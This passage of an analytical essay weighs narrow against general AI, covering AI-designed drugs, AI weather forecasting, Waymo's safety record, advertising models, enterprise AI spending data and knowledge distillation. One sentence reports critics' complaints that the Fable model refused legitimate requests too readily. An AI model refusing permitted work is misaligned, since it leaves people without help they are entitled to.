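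Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how long the later stages still take. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule. The company says it went from the protein to a candidate drug in about 18 months, finishing in early 2021, before AlphaFold 2 was public. In a later Phase 2 trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each of those two groups had fewer than 20 people, so the result was promising but far from conclusive.

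Insilico dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib on 9 September 2026, according to its announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*. The company calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, which would put the drug on the market in 2029 or 2030. AI-assisted design took a year and a half, and the other steps would have taken eight or nine years. A general model that designed the molecule in an afternoon would therefore have shortened the timeline only slightly, unless it could also help to choose proteins that matter more to the disease or run trials faster.

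### Weather forecasting

A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses a supercomputer to solve the equations of physics for each cell, one short step at a time. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put an AI alternative, AIFS, into daily operation in February 2025. AIFS was trained on more than forty years of past weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and then repeats the step with its own output, so a ten-day forecast takes forty steps.

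*ECMWF's AI forecasts become operational* (2025) reports that AIFS beat physics-based models by up to 20 percent on many measures, including the paths of tropical cyclones, and that it uses about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. In July 2025 ECMWF added an ensemble version, which produces many slightly different forecasts to show how likely each outcome is.

The centre still runs its physics-based model. When AIFS was introduced, the older model's grid points were about 9 kilometres apart, compared with about 30 for AIFS, so it could show more local detail. AIFS also depends on physics. Its training data came from combining old observations with a physical model, and each new forecast starts from an estimate of current conditions made in the same way. The AI has replaced only the computationally demanding step of running the forecast forward.

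Weather forecasting resembles protein folding in other ways too. It has a huge archive, a fixed input and output, and daily observations to test forecasts against. As with AlphaFold, the public gets most of the benefit, since governments pay for the centre and it has made its forecasts free to use. AI's own contribution is smaller than the total value of weather forecasts, because physics-based models already gave useful warnings several days ahead. Farmers and airlines still benefit from going from a good forecast to a somewhat better one, and this improvement did not require a language model.

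### Driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, gives more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which Waymo's cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The analysis is Waymo's own, but the sample is large enough to make a big reduction in injuries credible. It is much weaker evidence about deaths. American drivers kill roughly 1.25 people per 100 million miles, so at that rate 270 million miles would produce only three or four deaths. With so few expected deaths, chance could easily make the fleet look safer or more dangerous than it is.

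At a hypothetical average fare of $20, Waymo's half a million rides a week would bring in about $520 million a year, less than Meta earns from advertising in a day. Unlike the makers of AlphaFold, Waymo collects a fare from every user, but each ride needs a car that the company has to buy, clean, recharge and repair. Some of the value goes to people who pay nothing, such as a cyclist whom a human driver would have hit.

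Driving is one task, but it includes many rare situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, while city rides continued. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

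Ngo expected narrow training to produce superhuman driverless cars before general training did, and Waymo's record on ordinary city streets suggests he was right. The freeway incidents show the weakness he described in jobs with little data. Even hundreds of millions of miles contain few examples of some events, such as a rolling police roadblock, while a human driver who has never seen one can usually guess what it means. Waymo also took well over a decade to become a substantial service after Google began the project in 2009. A society that relied on narrow AI would need many more projects like it.

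### Advertising and recommendations

When a person opens Instagram, Meta's software has to choose an advertisement from a very large number of candidates. Suppose one advertiser offers $2 for each click and another offers $1. If the model predicts that 1 percent of viewers like this one will click on the first advertisement and 3 percent on the second, the second is worth more to Meta:

First: $2 × 0.01 = 2 cents per view

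Second: $1 × 0.03 = 3 cents per view

If a worse model put both chances at 1 percent, Meta would show the first advertisement and lose a cent. Over a billion views, that comes to $10 million. (Real auctions also consider the quality of the advertisement, and the winner usually pays less than its full bid.)

Advertising is probably the largest business built on narrow AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's advertising revenue was $63 billion, more than twice the combined revenue of the two leading sellers of general models. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion, and OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion is about $12.5 billion a quarter. Google made $74 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025.

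These totals show how much business passes through narrow models. The revenue that the models cause is a different quantity:

revenue caused by a model = revenue with it − revenue without it

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), two Netflix executives, wrote in *The Netflix Recommender System* that recommendations influenced about 80 percent of the hours people watched. They estimated that the system was worth more than $1 billion a year, mostly because it kept customers from cancelling. Netflix's revenue that year was about $6.8 billion, so the system was responsible for perhaps a seventh of it. That share is much smaller than 80 percent because people without recommendations would still have found something to watch.

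*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Meta stopped ranking posts for some Facebook and Instagram users and showed them the newest posts first. They spent less time on the apps, but the experiment was about politics, not advertising revenue. A change at Apple gives a better idea of the money involved. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused, which deprived Meta's models of some of their data. Meta's finance chief told investors in February 2022 that the change would cost about $10 billion that year, or nearly 9 percent of the previous year's advertising revenue. The models kept working with the remaining data, so losing the models entirely would presumably have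 cost more. It is hard to say how much more, because newspapers and television sold a great deal of advertising with hardly any targeting, and Meta would still have had billions of users to offer advertisers.

Revenue can also overstate what advertising adds to the economy. If a better model helps one shoe shop take a customer from another, Meta gets paid, the first shop gains and the second loses. Society gains only if the customer ends up with shoes that suit them better or cost less. Revenue understates AlphaFold's value, because most of its benefits don't appear in anyone's accounts. Meta's models bring in far more revenue than AlphaFold, but AlphaFold could well be worth more to society.

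### Are these systems staying narrow?

General models have started to work on proteins, at first by running narrow models. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had designed proteins to attach to 15 targets, and laboratory tests confirmed success on 14. *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) points out that Claude did this by choosing and running existing narrow models. It followed a prompt of about 30,000 tokens explaining how to run such a project, and the work took 12,500 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips. Someone with little training in protein design could now ask for the same thing in ordinary language. The general model makes the narrow ones more useful, but it would have had little to offer without them.

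By November, general models could do some of the work unaided. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that models designed proteins using only reasoning and code, with laboratory evidence of binding across five targets. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave models the beginning of a little-studied bacterial protein and asked for the next amino acid. Claude Fable 5.2 predicted it better than every open protein language model Tu ran. It could also predict amino acids in proteins first published in August 2026, but it failed when Tu shuffled the sequence, so it had learned real patterns. Other companies' frontier models showed no such ability.

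Tu's explanation is that Anthropic trained Claude on large numbers of protein sequences. If so, the general model gained specialist skill by being trained on the kind of data specialist models use, and the cost of adding another field evidently didn't deter Anthropic. This counts against Goldfeder and colleagues' expectation that a system with many tasks will perform worse than a specialist, at least where the generalist's developer can spend far more on training than the specialist's.

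But predicting the next amino acid is much easier than predicting a structure. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested 12 general coding agents on proteins from the 2024 CASP structure-prediction contest and barred them from using other neural networks. Fable 5.2 did best, averaging 56.9 on the contest's 100-point scale when it could search databases of known sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it couldn't. The agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins with a close relative in the database, but scored less than half as much on proteins with no relative there.

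That pattern suggests that the agents mostly adapt known structures. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang goes further, arguing that they rely on memory, though he also cites a test in which they beat the best automated methods from the early CASP contests. The narrow systems are still clearly better for a drug designer working on an unfamiliar protein, but their lead over general models is much smaller than in 2020, when a language model could do nothing useful with the problem.

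Owners of narrow systems are also adding general models to them. Isomorphic says it combines its simulation models with agents that "navigate and reason over" biological systems. Waymo said in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it had trained part of its driving software using Google's general model, Gemini, to help with rare and confusing scenes. A fast component tracks nearby objects, while the Gemini-based one interprets events such as a vehicle on fire ahead. Waymo's system still only drives cars, but it now draws some of its knowledge of the world from a general model. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in January 2026 that Meta was working on merging language models with its recommendation and advertising systems.

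A ban on general models would therefore affect these fields unevenly. AIFS and AlphaFold 2 run without any general model and could continue unchanged, although AlphaFold 2's designers borrowed a training technique from an early language model. Meta built its advertising business long before it added a language model, so it would probably lose an improvement but keep most of the revenue. Waymo could have more trouble because its general component is meant to handle strange situations that rarely appear in its driving data.

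## What businesses pay for

Spending records are the most direct evidence of which AI systems businesses choose. Nearly all the models in the 2026 records are general, so the figures mostly show how buyers choose between general models at different prices, rather than between general and narrow ones. Expensive general models took most of the money, while cheap models processed most of the text in at least one large marketplace.

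### Where the money goes

Ramp, an American company that issues corporate cards and pays bills for other businesses, publishes a monthly analysis of its customers' AI spending. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, its lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reports that four families of frontier models accounted for 69.5 percent of spending in October 2026, up from 67.7 percent. The four were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra. Both companies also sell much cheaper models, so their customers were paying extra for work they considered better.

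Engineering teams made 72 percent of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. This complicates the case for general models, because a company that buys Claude and uses it almost entirely for programming may not care that the model is general. A model that could only program might do just as well, and Cursor's Composer 2 came close to the frontier on Cursor's own test after extra training in programming. But programming draws on a lot of other knowledge. An engineer who asks for payroll software needs a model with some knowledge of payroll.

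Customer support teams accounted for another 13.3 percent of the spending, up from 0.8 percent in June. Kharazian thinks they may be using the models to run chatbots, and expects cheaper and faster models to suit this kind of work. Fin also reports that its specialised model beats frontier models at customer support, so support is a good place to look for a move away from frontier models.

A small group of companies accounts for most of these totals. In Ramp's data, 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of these businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The median firm in the top 1 percent spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm overall spends $16.32. If the top group cut its spending by a tenth, everyone else would have to spend 40 percent more to make up the difference.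 The preference for frontier models therefore comes mainly from a few rich and technically skilled buyers, which fits SemiAnalysis's prediction about where the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from.

Anthropic's own accounts also suggest that heavy users find its models worth the price. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous year. The company put its net revenue retention at about 900 percent, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, even though cheaper general models were on sale. But some customers build Anthropic's models into their own products, as Fin did before it made Apex, and they can leave quickly if a specialised model does the job better.

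Ramp's figures have some obvious biases. They cover only American businesses that chose Ramp, and Ramp sells software for managing spending on tokens, so it benefits when companies worry about their AI bills.

### Fable 5 and falling prices

The launch of Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 was a test of how much more businesses would pay for a better model. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, published in August, called it the best model on the market. A month after launch, however, it made up only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of the money they spent there. Those shares imply that a Fable token cost about twice as much as the average token from Anthropic's other models:

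(11.4 ÷ 6) ÷ (88.6 ÷ 94) ≈ 2

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about half as much as Fable, made up 25 percent of OpenAI's tokens. Ramp concluded that Fable had reached a limit on what businesses would pay, and added that the true share was probably even lower because the sample leaned towards technology companies.

Price may not be the only explanation. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) reports that critics of the first release also complained about data sharing and about the model refusing legitimate requests too readily. A bank that can't accept the data terms won't buy the model at any price. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions Fable's data-retention terms among the reasons Anthropic grew more slowly in the third quarter, along with an impressive rival in OpenAI's Astra. A month is also a short time for a large company to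 test a new model and move work to it.

Even if Ramp is right about price, its finding is weak evidence about narrow AI, because the other 94 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic also came from general models. Buyers declined to pay twice as much for the most capable model, which suggests that the extra capability was worth less than its price for much of their work. The cheaper models they bought instead were about as broad, so they gave up little breadth by choosing them.

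The average price of tokens was falling too. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put it at $0.68 per million tokens in September, down 41 percent from a peak of $1.15 in March. OpenAI and Anthropic had cut their prices, and the growth in volume came from cheaper general models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet series. Some businesses had made these models the default for all their staff. Frontier models supplied 45 percent of tokens, down from a peak of 53 percent in August.

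The average price per token can fall a long way even if no model's price changes. If a company buys half its tokens at $2 per million and half at $0.50, it pays $1.25 on average. If it then buys only a fifth at $2 and the rest at $0.50, the average drops to $0.80. But Kharazian reports that the average recently dropped another 21 percent in a single month while frontier models' share of spending rose slightly, so buyers leaving those models can't easily explain the latest drop. Price cuts on frontier models probably contributed more.

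Few of Ramp's customers had turned to open-weight models either. As a rough measure, Ramp counts businesses that pay for model-serving platforms, which offer hundreds of models from different developers. These businesses grew from 4.5 percent of those buying AI in January to 6.4 percent in August. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that 96.4 percent of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Their median spending on AI was $248 per employee in June, about 23 times that of the median business buying AI. Ramp thinks heavy users are using cheaper models to do more with AI, rather than to replace the expensive models.

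Counting customers can't establish whether that is true. A company that moved nine-tenths of its work to DeepSeek and kept a few Claude subscriptions would still count as an Anthropic customer. Ramp's measure can also overcount companies that use open-weight models, because the platforms sell closed models too. It can undercount them because a company can run an open-weight model on its own servers without a platform.

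Sellers feel pressure from cheaper models. Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching was "existential and, frankly, escalating" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). Anthropic may be especially exposed, because about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by usage (Kedrosky, *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, 2026).

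Price reductions on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, according to the IPO prospectus it amended in November, quoted in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so Anthropic lost about a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had, assuming customers would have used the models just as much at the old prices. The lower prices probably led to some of the extra usage, which would make the real loss smaller.

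Cheap models can push prices down even if hardly anyone switches to them. Patience (2026) writes in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price." Suppose a cheap model does a job for 10 cents, and a frontier model's better answer is worth an extra 30 cents to the buyer. The frontier developer can charge up to 40 cents. If the cheap model's price drops to 2 cents, the frontier developer may keep every customer, but only by lowering its price to 32 cents or less.

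### Most of the tokens, a quarter of the money

OpenRouter runs a marketplace where developers can use models from dozens of companies. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens and 209 billion requests from December 2025 to November 2026. Open-weight models handled 31 percent of the tokens in the first week of that period and 73 percent in the week of 9 November. Closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters, still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending.

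Both figures can be true because closed models cost much more per token. Suppose customers use 100 million tokens, and pay $0.10 per million for open-weight models and $0.75 for closed ones:

Open-weight models: 73 million tokens × $0.10 per million = $7.30

Closed models: 27 million tokens × $0.75 per million = $20.25

Closed models would then account for 73.5 percent of spending but only 27 percent of tokens. The prices are invented, but their ratio is about right. If OpenRouter's two shares cover the same period, customers paid on average between seven and eight times as much for a token from a closed model as for one from an open model.

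Tokens are also a poor measure of how much work a model does. An agent may send the same files and earlier results back to the model at every step, so the model may reread a long file a hundred times while writing only a page of new text. Developers store this repeated text so that the model can process it again cheaply. Compared with a stored token on OpenRouter, an ordinary input token costs nearly 8 times as much and an output token costs 28 times as much. By November, agents were sending 79 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, so a good deal of the growth in tokens must come from rereading.

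Spending is an imperfect measure too, and neither a model's share of spending nor its share of tokens shows which tasks it did. A company might use a cheap model to read thousands of routine error reports and an expensive one to work out how to redesign the software that produced them. The cheap model would account for most of the tokens and the expensive one for most of the spending, but the company might be unwilling to give up either.

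OpenRouter's customers are also an unusual group. A company that only wants Claude has little reason to buy it through a marketplace, so OpenRouter's users are likely to be those who compare models and prices. OpenRouter acknowledges that it isn't the whole market. Its figures are consistent with Ramp's if open-weight models are popular among the small share of businesses that use such platforms and still rare among the rest.

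The 73 percent share is not evidence of demand for narrow AI, because the leading open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi and those from DeepSeek, are general. Some customers may have fine-tuned one for a single job, as Cursor and Fin did, but OpenRouter's token shares don't show how many.

### Demand for specialised models

Some surveys and forecasts cover specialised models. In January 2026 the venture capital firm a16z published a survey of 100 executives at companies among the world's 2,000 largest. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports that 78 percent of these companies used OpenAI's models in their operations and 44 percent used Anthropic's. OpenAI received about 56 percent of their spending on models.

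The same survey found that large companies had moved away from fine-tuning and were instead writing better instructions and sending different tasks to different models. Start-ups, however, often used fine-tuned open-weight models. More than a third of the large companies preferred closed models, partly because those models were improving quickly and partly because the companies employed few AI specialists. A company without specialists will find it hard to build or maintain a specialised model, even if the model would be cheaper to run.

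The survey also found that 81 percent of the companies were using or testing three or more families of models. They tended to use OpenAI's for general chatbots and customer support, and Anthropic's for software and data analysis. Each supplier had an advantage in some kinds of work, but both sold general models, and a customer could have used either supplier's models for all of these tasks.

a16z invests in OpenAI, as Wang and colleagues say near the start. The respondents were not a random sample, and all came from companies already deploying AI. They also answered before most of the year's growth in open-weight models, so their attitudes may have changed. The interest in OpenAI is a reason to be careful with comparisons between suppliers, but it bears less directly on the finding about fine-tuning, because start-ups and large companies differed in a way that skills and budgets could easily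 explain.

The research firm Gartner (2026) is more optimistic about specialised models. In July it forecast that spending on domain-specific language models and other specialised generative models would grow by 210 percent in 2026. Its forecast covers four categories:

| Category | 2025 | 2026 | Growth | Added spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ("foundation") generative models | $11.4 billion | $23.4 billion | 104% | $11.9 billion |
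| Domain-specific and specialised generative models | $1.6 billion | $4.9 billion | 210% | $3.3 billion |
| Platforms for developing AI applications | $6.9 billion | $9.5 billion | 39% | $2.7 billion |
| Platforms for data science and machine learning | $19.4 billion | $26.4 billion | 36% | $7.0 billion |

Spending on specialised models is growing twice as fast in percentage terms as spending on general models because it started from so little, but spending on general models is rising by more than three times as many dollars. If both growth rates continued, specialised models would overtake general ones in 2030, but spending on them would by then exceed $450 billion a year, and markets rarely triple every year for that long.

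Gartner's amounts are hard to reconcile with company accounts. Rijo gives Anthropic's revenue as $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter. That is about $33 billion from one company in nine months, compared with Gartner's $23.4 billion for all foundation models in the whole year. Gartner must be counting a smaller part of the market or have started from too low a figure. Its ratio between general and specialised models could still be roughly right if it undercounted both by the same proportion, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

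Some of the specialised models in such a forecast may also be general models with extra training, like Composer 2. Growth in this category would benefit companies that adapt models, but it wouldn't show that businesses could manage without general ones.

Ramp's list of fast-growing suppliers has some better candidates for narrow AI. Kharazian (2026), in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, cites TypeSafe AI's Jev as an example of a model designed for specific business uses. Its adoption rose by one percentage point within a month. That is fast, but adoption measures how many firms paid anything, not how much work they gave the model.

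The same list includes Runway and Higgsfield AI, which sell tools for making images and video. The tools can depict almost anything but can't review a contract, so they are closer to narrow systems than Claude is. Businesses use them mostly for advertising and social media, and Kharazian expects them to raise total AI spending because images and video cost more to generate than text. Their growth is evidence that companies will pay for a separate system when they need a different kind of output.

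### What AI spending records leave out

Most purchases of narrow AI don't look like purchases of AI. When an employee takes a Waymo for work, for example, the company pays for a taxi. The table shows where some of these purchases would normally appear in a company's accounts.

| What the company pays for | The AI behind it | Where the cost appears |
|---|---|---|
| Claude tokens for programming | A frontier model | AI spending |
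| DeepSeek tokens through a marketplace | A cheap general model | AI spending |
| Customer-support software from Fin | A specialised model and several narrow ones | Software |
| Advertisements on Instagram | Narrow ranking models | Marketing |
| A fraud detector that a bank builds for itself | A narrow model | Wages and computing |

Only the first two rows would show up clearly in a record of token purchases, and both are purchases of general models, so it is unsurprising that general models dominate such a record. A bank might save far more money from its fraud detector than from its chatbots, but the detector would not appear in its token bills.

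Purchases of finished software are especially easy to misread because the buyer often doesn't choose the model inside it. Wang and colleagues found that large companies were increasingly buying AI applications from other firms instead of building their own, and that 65 percent preferred to buy from established suppliers when they could. When Fin replaced Claude with Apex, its customers went on paying for the same support software, so the move from a general model to a specialised one wouldn't have appeared in their accounts. A software company could also replace an old narrow system with a general model without the change appearing there.

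Gartner's last category, platforms for data science and machine learning, gives a very rough idea of how much in-house work is missing from the token records. Companies use these platforms to build their own models, many of which forecast demand, estimate credit risk or detect fraud. Gartner expects businesses to spend $26.4 billion on the platforms in 2026, more than on general generative models. The comparison is shaky because Gartner's figure for general models looks too low and some companies use the platforms to work with language models. The platform figure also leaves out the salaries of the people who use the tools. Still, it suggests that a large market for narrow AI exists outside the figures people usually cite.

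### Why price is a poor guide to value

The price of a token depends on how scarce it is as well as how useful it is. Frontier models were expensive in 2026 partly because the computers that run them were in short supply. In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, and Rijo quotes the company as saying this cost significantly more than computing under its long-term contracts. If more data centres open and prices fall, the models' answers will be just as useful as before.

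Lower prices can even make spending fall while value rises. Suppose a firm pays a model 50 cents to summarise each of 10,000 contracts, and each summary is worth $5 to it. The price then drops to 8 cents, and the firm decides to summarise 40,000 routine letters as well, at a value of 30 cents each:

Before: spending of $5,000 for summaries worth $50,000

After: spending of $4,000 for summaries worth $62,000

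The seller's revenue falls by 20 percent, and the value of the work goes up by 24 percent. The firm's gain after costs rises from $45,000 to $58,000.

Something like this may be happening on a large scale. OpenRouter reports that paid tokens on its marketplace grew 52-fold between early January and late November, while spending grew 8.4-fold, so the average price per token fell by 84 percent. Value probably grew more than spending did. It almost certainly grew less than tokens did, because many of the new tokens come from rereading the same text and because people tend to do the most valuable work first. In the example, the letters made up four-fifths of the summaries but less than a fifth of the value.

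A business normally expects work to be worth at least what it pays for it. If it pays $10 for a job that a cheaper model would do for $1, it presumably expects the better result to be worth at least $9 more. The frontier models' 69.5 percent share of spending is therefore evidence that capability is valuable to heavy users. Their share of the value may be smaller, though, because cheaper models may leave their buyers with a much larger gain per dollar spent. Some spending also isn't deliberate. A consultant told Axios about a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month.

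Spending understates the value of general models, because their prices are falling, and of narrow models that are free to use, such as AlphaFold. There is no reason to think it understates both by the same amount.

### What a real move to narrow AI would look like

To show that businesses were moving to narrow AI, a researcher would have to follow the same tasks at the same companies over time. Support departments would be a good place to start, since Ramp now tracks their spending separately. The researcher would need to measure the share of customers' problems that each kind of system resolved, because spending on general models could fall just because they had become cheaper. The shift would be real if systems that can only do support work took over a growing share of cases from general models, without lowering quality or sending more cases to human staff.

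A preference for dedicated systems would also have to last. When the price of a general model drops by 80 percent, as the price of GPT-5.6 Luna did in July, a dedicated system may no longer be worth its upkeep. Keeping one after such a cut would be much stronger evidence of a preference than adopting one while general models were expensive. The researcher would also need to check which models the products use, since a single-purpose support tool may still send every question to a general model like Claude.

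Fin switched from Claude to Apex and from GPT to a fine-tuned Qwen model. These are nearly examples of narrow systems replacing general ones, but both replacements started as general models. The large companies in a16z's survey were moving the other way, from fine-tuning models to giving them better instructions.

These records don't show what businesses would do if a ban stopped them from buying general models. General models became cheaper through most of 2026, so companies had little reason to look for substitutes. In a long shortage or after a steep price rise, some companies might replace general models with dedicated systems at little cost, others might go back to paying people, and others might stop doing the work. The proportion making each choice would be better evidence of the value of generality than another year of falling prices.

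## Small specialised models made from large general ones

Fin's Apex and Cursor's Composer 2 started as very large models and stayed large. Much of the hope for cheap specialised AI is about small models, with under about 10 billion parameters. Developers often make these by distillation, which means training a small model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). A student can do one job for a fraction of its teacher's running cost. Its developer may still lose money if general models get cheaper before the student has done enough work to recover the cost of making it. Developers also usually need a general model to make the student.

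### How distillation works

In ordinary training, a photograph of a BMW is labelled "BMW", and every other answer counts as equally wrong. A trained network's output contains more information. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) points out that such a network gives "garbage truck" a very small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. A small model trained to match those probabilities also learns which things resemble each other.

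The probabilities of wrong answers are often too close to zero to affect training much, so Hinton and colleagues soften them. A network gives each possible answer a score, z, and this formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of answer i = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ (sum of exp(z_j ÷ T) over all answers j)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together, as in this example with invented scores:

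| Answer | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 10 | 99.7% | 76.6% |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0.25% | 17.1% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.005% | 6.3% |

Training then adjusts the student to reduce a loss with two parts:

loss = w × T² × H(teacher at T, student at T) + (1 − w) × H(correct answer, student at 1)

H is the cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the student's probabilities match the target. The first part compares the student with the softened teacher, and the second compares it with the true label. The weight w balances the two, and Hinton and colleagues got the best results when the first part counted for much more. The factor T² compensates for softening, which weakens the training signal by about that factor.

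"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports tests on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities. Another run left every 3 out of the small network's training images. After its bias against answering "3" was corrected, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. Its only information about 3s came from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

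A language model predicts the next token, so a teacher can supply probabilities for every position in a text. Developers can also have the teacher write text and fine-tune the student on it, which works even if they can't see the teacher's probabilities. To pass on reasoning, they have the teacher write out its steps as well as its answer, and the student learns to produce both.

But a student trained only on its teacher's text gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. If it makes an error early in a calculation, it has to continue from a point that its training text may never have included. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write its own attempts, which the teacher then scores token by token. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) gives the score as:

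feedback = log(teacher's probability for the token) − log(student's probability for the token)

If the student gave a token a probability of 50 percent and the teacher would have given it 5 percent, the feedback is about −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. A student can get feedback on thousands of tokens from one long answer, whereas reinforcement learning often gives it a single reward at the end. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's small models learn first from their teachers' outputs and then from the teachers' feedback on their own outputs.

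### What a teacher adds

DeepSeek tested whether a smaller model could learn to reason equally well without a teacher. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800,000 examples generated by its much larger R1 model. It also trained a Qwen model of the same size by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. The scores are percentages:

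| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, even though DeepSeek gave it no reinforcement learning, which would probably have improved it further. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar result for an 8-billion-parameter Alibaba model that initially scored 55.0 on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 and took 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4 in 1,800 hours, not including the time spent training the teacher model.

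Reinforcement learning can only reward good answers that a model already produces sometimes, and a weak model may produce very few. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that a model trained this way stays within the limits of its base model, while distillation can add new ways of reasoning from a teacher model. In DeepSeek's early attempts, reinforcement learning alone did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. Small models can still learn something without a teacher. In a later attempt, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 22.3 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary version.

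The smallest students lose a lot of breadth. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not trained to reason at length. It also had a higher rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site. But it scored 33.8 percent on the science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9 percent, and got about half GPT-4o's score on LiveCodeBench.

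A small student model can even outperform its teacher on a single task. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports this for logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. The teacher, which had 8 billion parameters and extra training on the puzzles, solved 64.5 percent of them. A student with 0.6 billion parameters eventually solved more.

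### When a teacher is worth its cost

DeepSeek and Alibaba already had large models to use as teachers. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied when a developer should spend compute on a teacher. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on English web text, and fitted a formula to predict a student's performance. They divided the compute into that used to train the student, to run the teacher on the student's training text, and to train the teacher.

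Suppose a student has 1 billion parameters and trains on 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 8 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token and six to train on it:

Training the student: 6 × 1 billion × 100 billion = 0.6 × 10²¹ operations

Running the teacher: 2 × 8 billion × 100 billion = 1.6 × 10²¹ operations

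Training the teacher: 6 × 8 billion × 160 billion = 7.7 × 10²¹ operations

The student accounts for 6 percent of the total. If the teacher already exists, the total falls by more than three-quarters, and it falls further if the developer reuses the teacher's stored outputs for several students.

Busbridge and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants one student and has no teacher should train the student directly. Distillation is more efficient only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to an amount of student training that increases with the student's size. With enough text and computation, direct training does at least as well even if the teacher already exists. Improving the teacher also helps only up to a point, after which the student can no longer imitate it well and performs worse.

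Small models are therefore cheap to make only if someone has another reason to pay for the large models they are made from. Developers of general models have that reason, because many customers pay to use these models directly.

Busbridge and colleagues found that direct training can catch up when they measured how well models predict ordinary web text. That text is plentiful, and a model trained on it is general anyway, so the finding doesn't show that a society could do without general teachers by spending more on computing. Step-by-step solutions like those R1 generated for its student models are much scarcer, and I doubt that direct training would catch up as easily there.

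### Nvidia's case for small models

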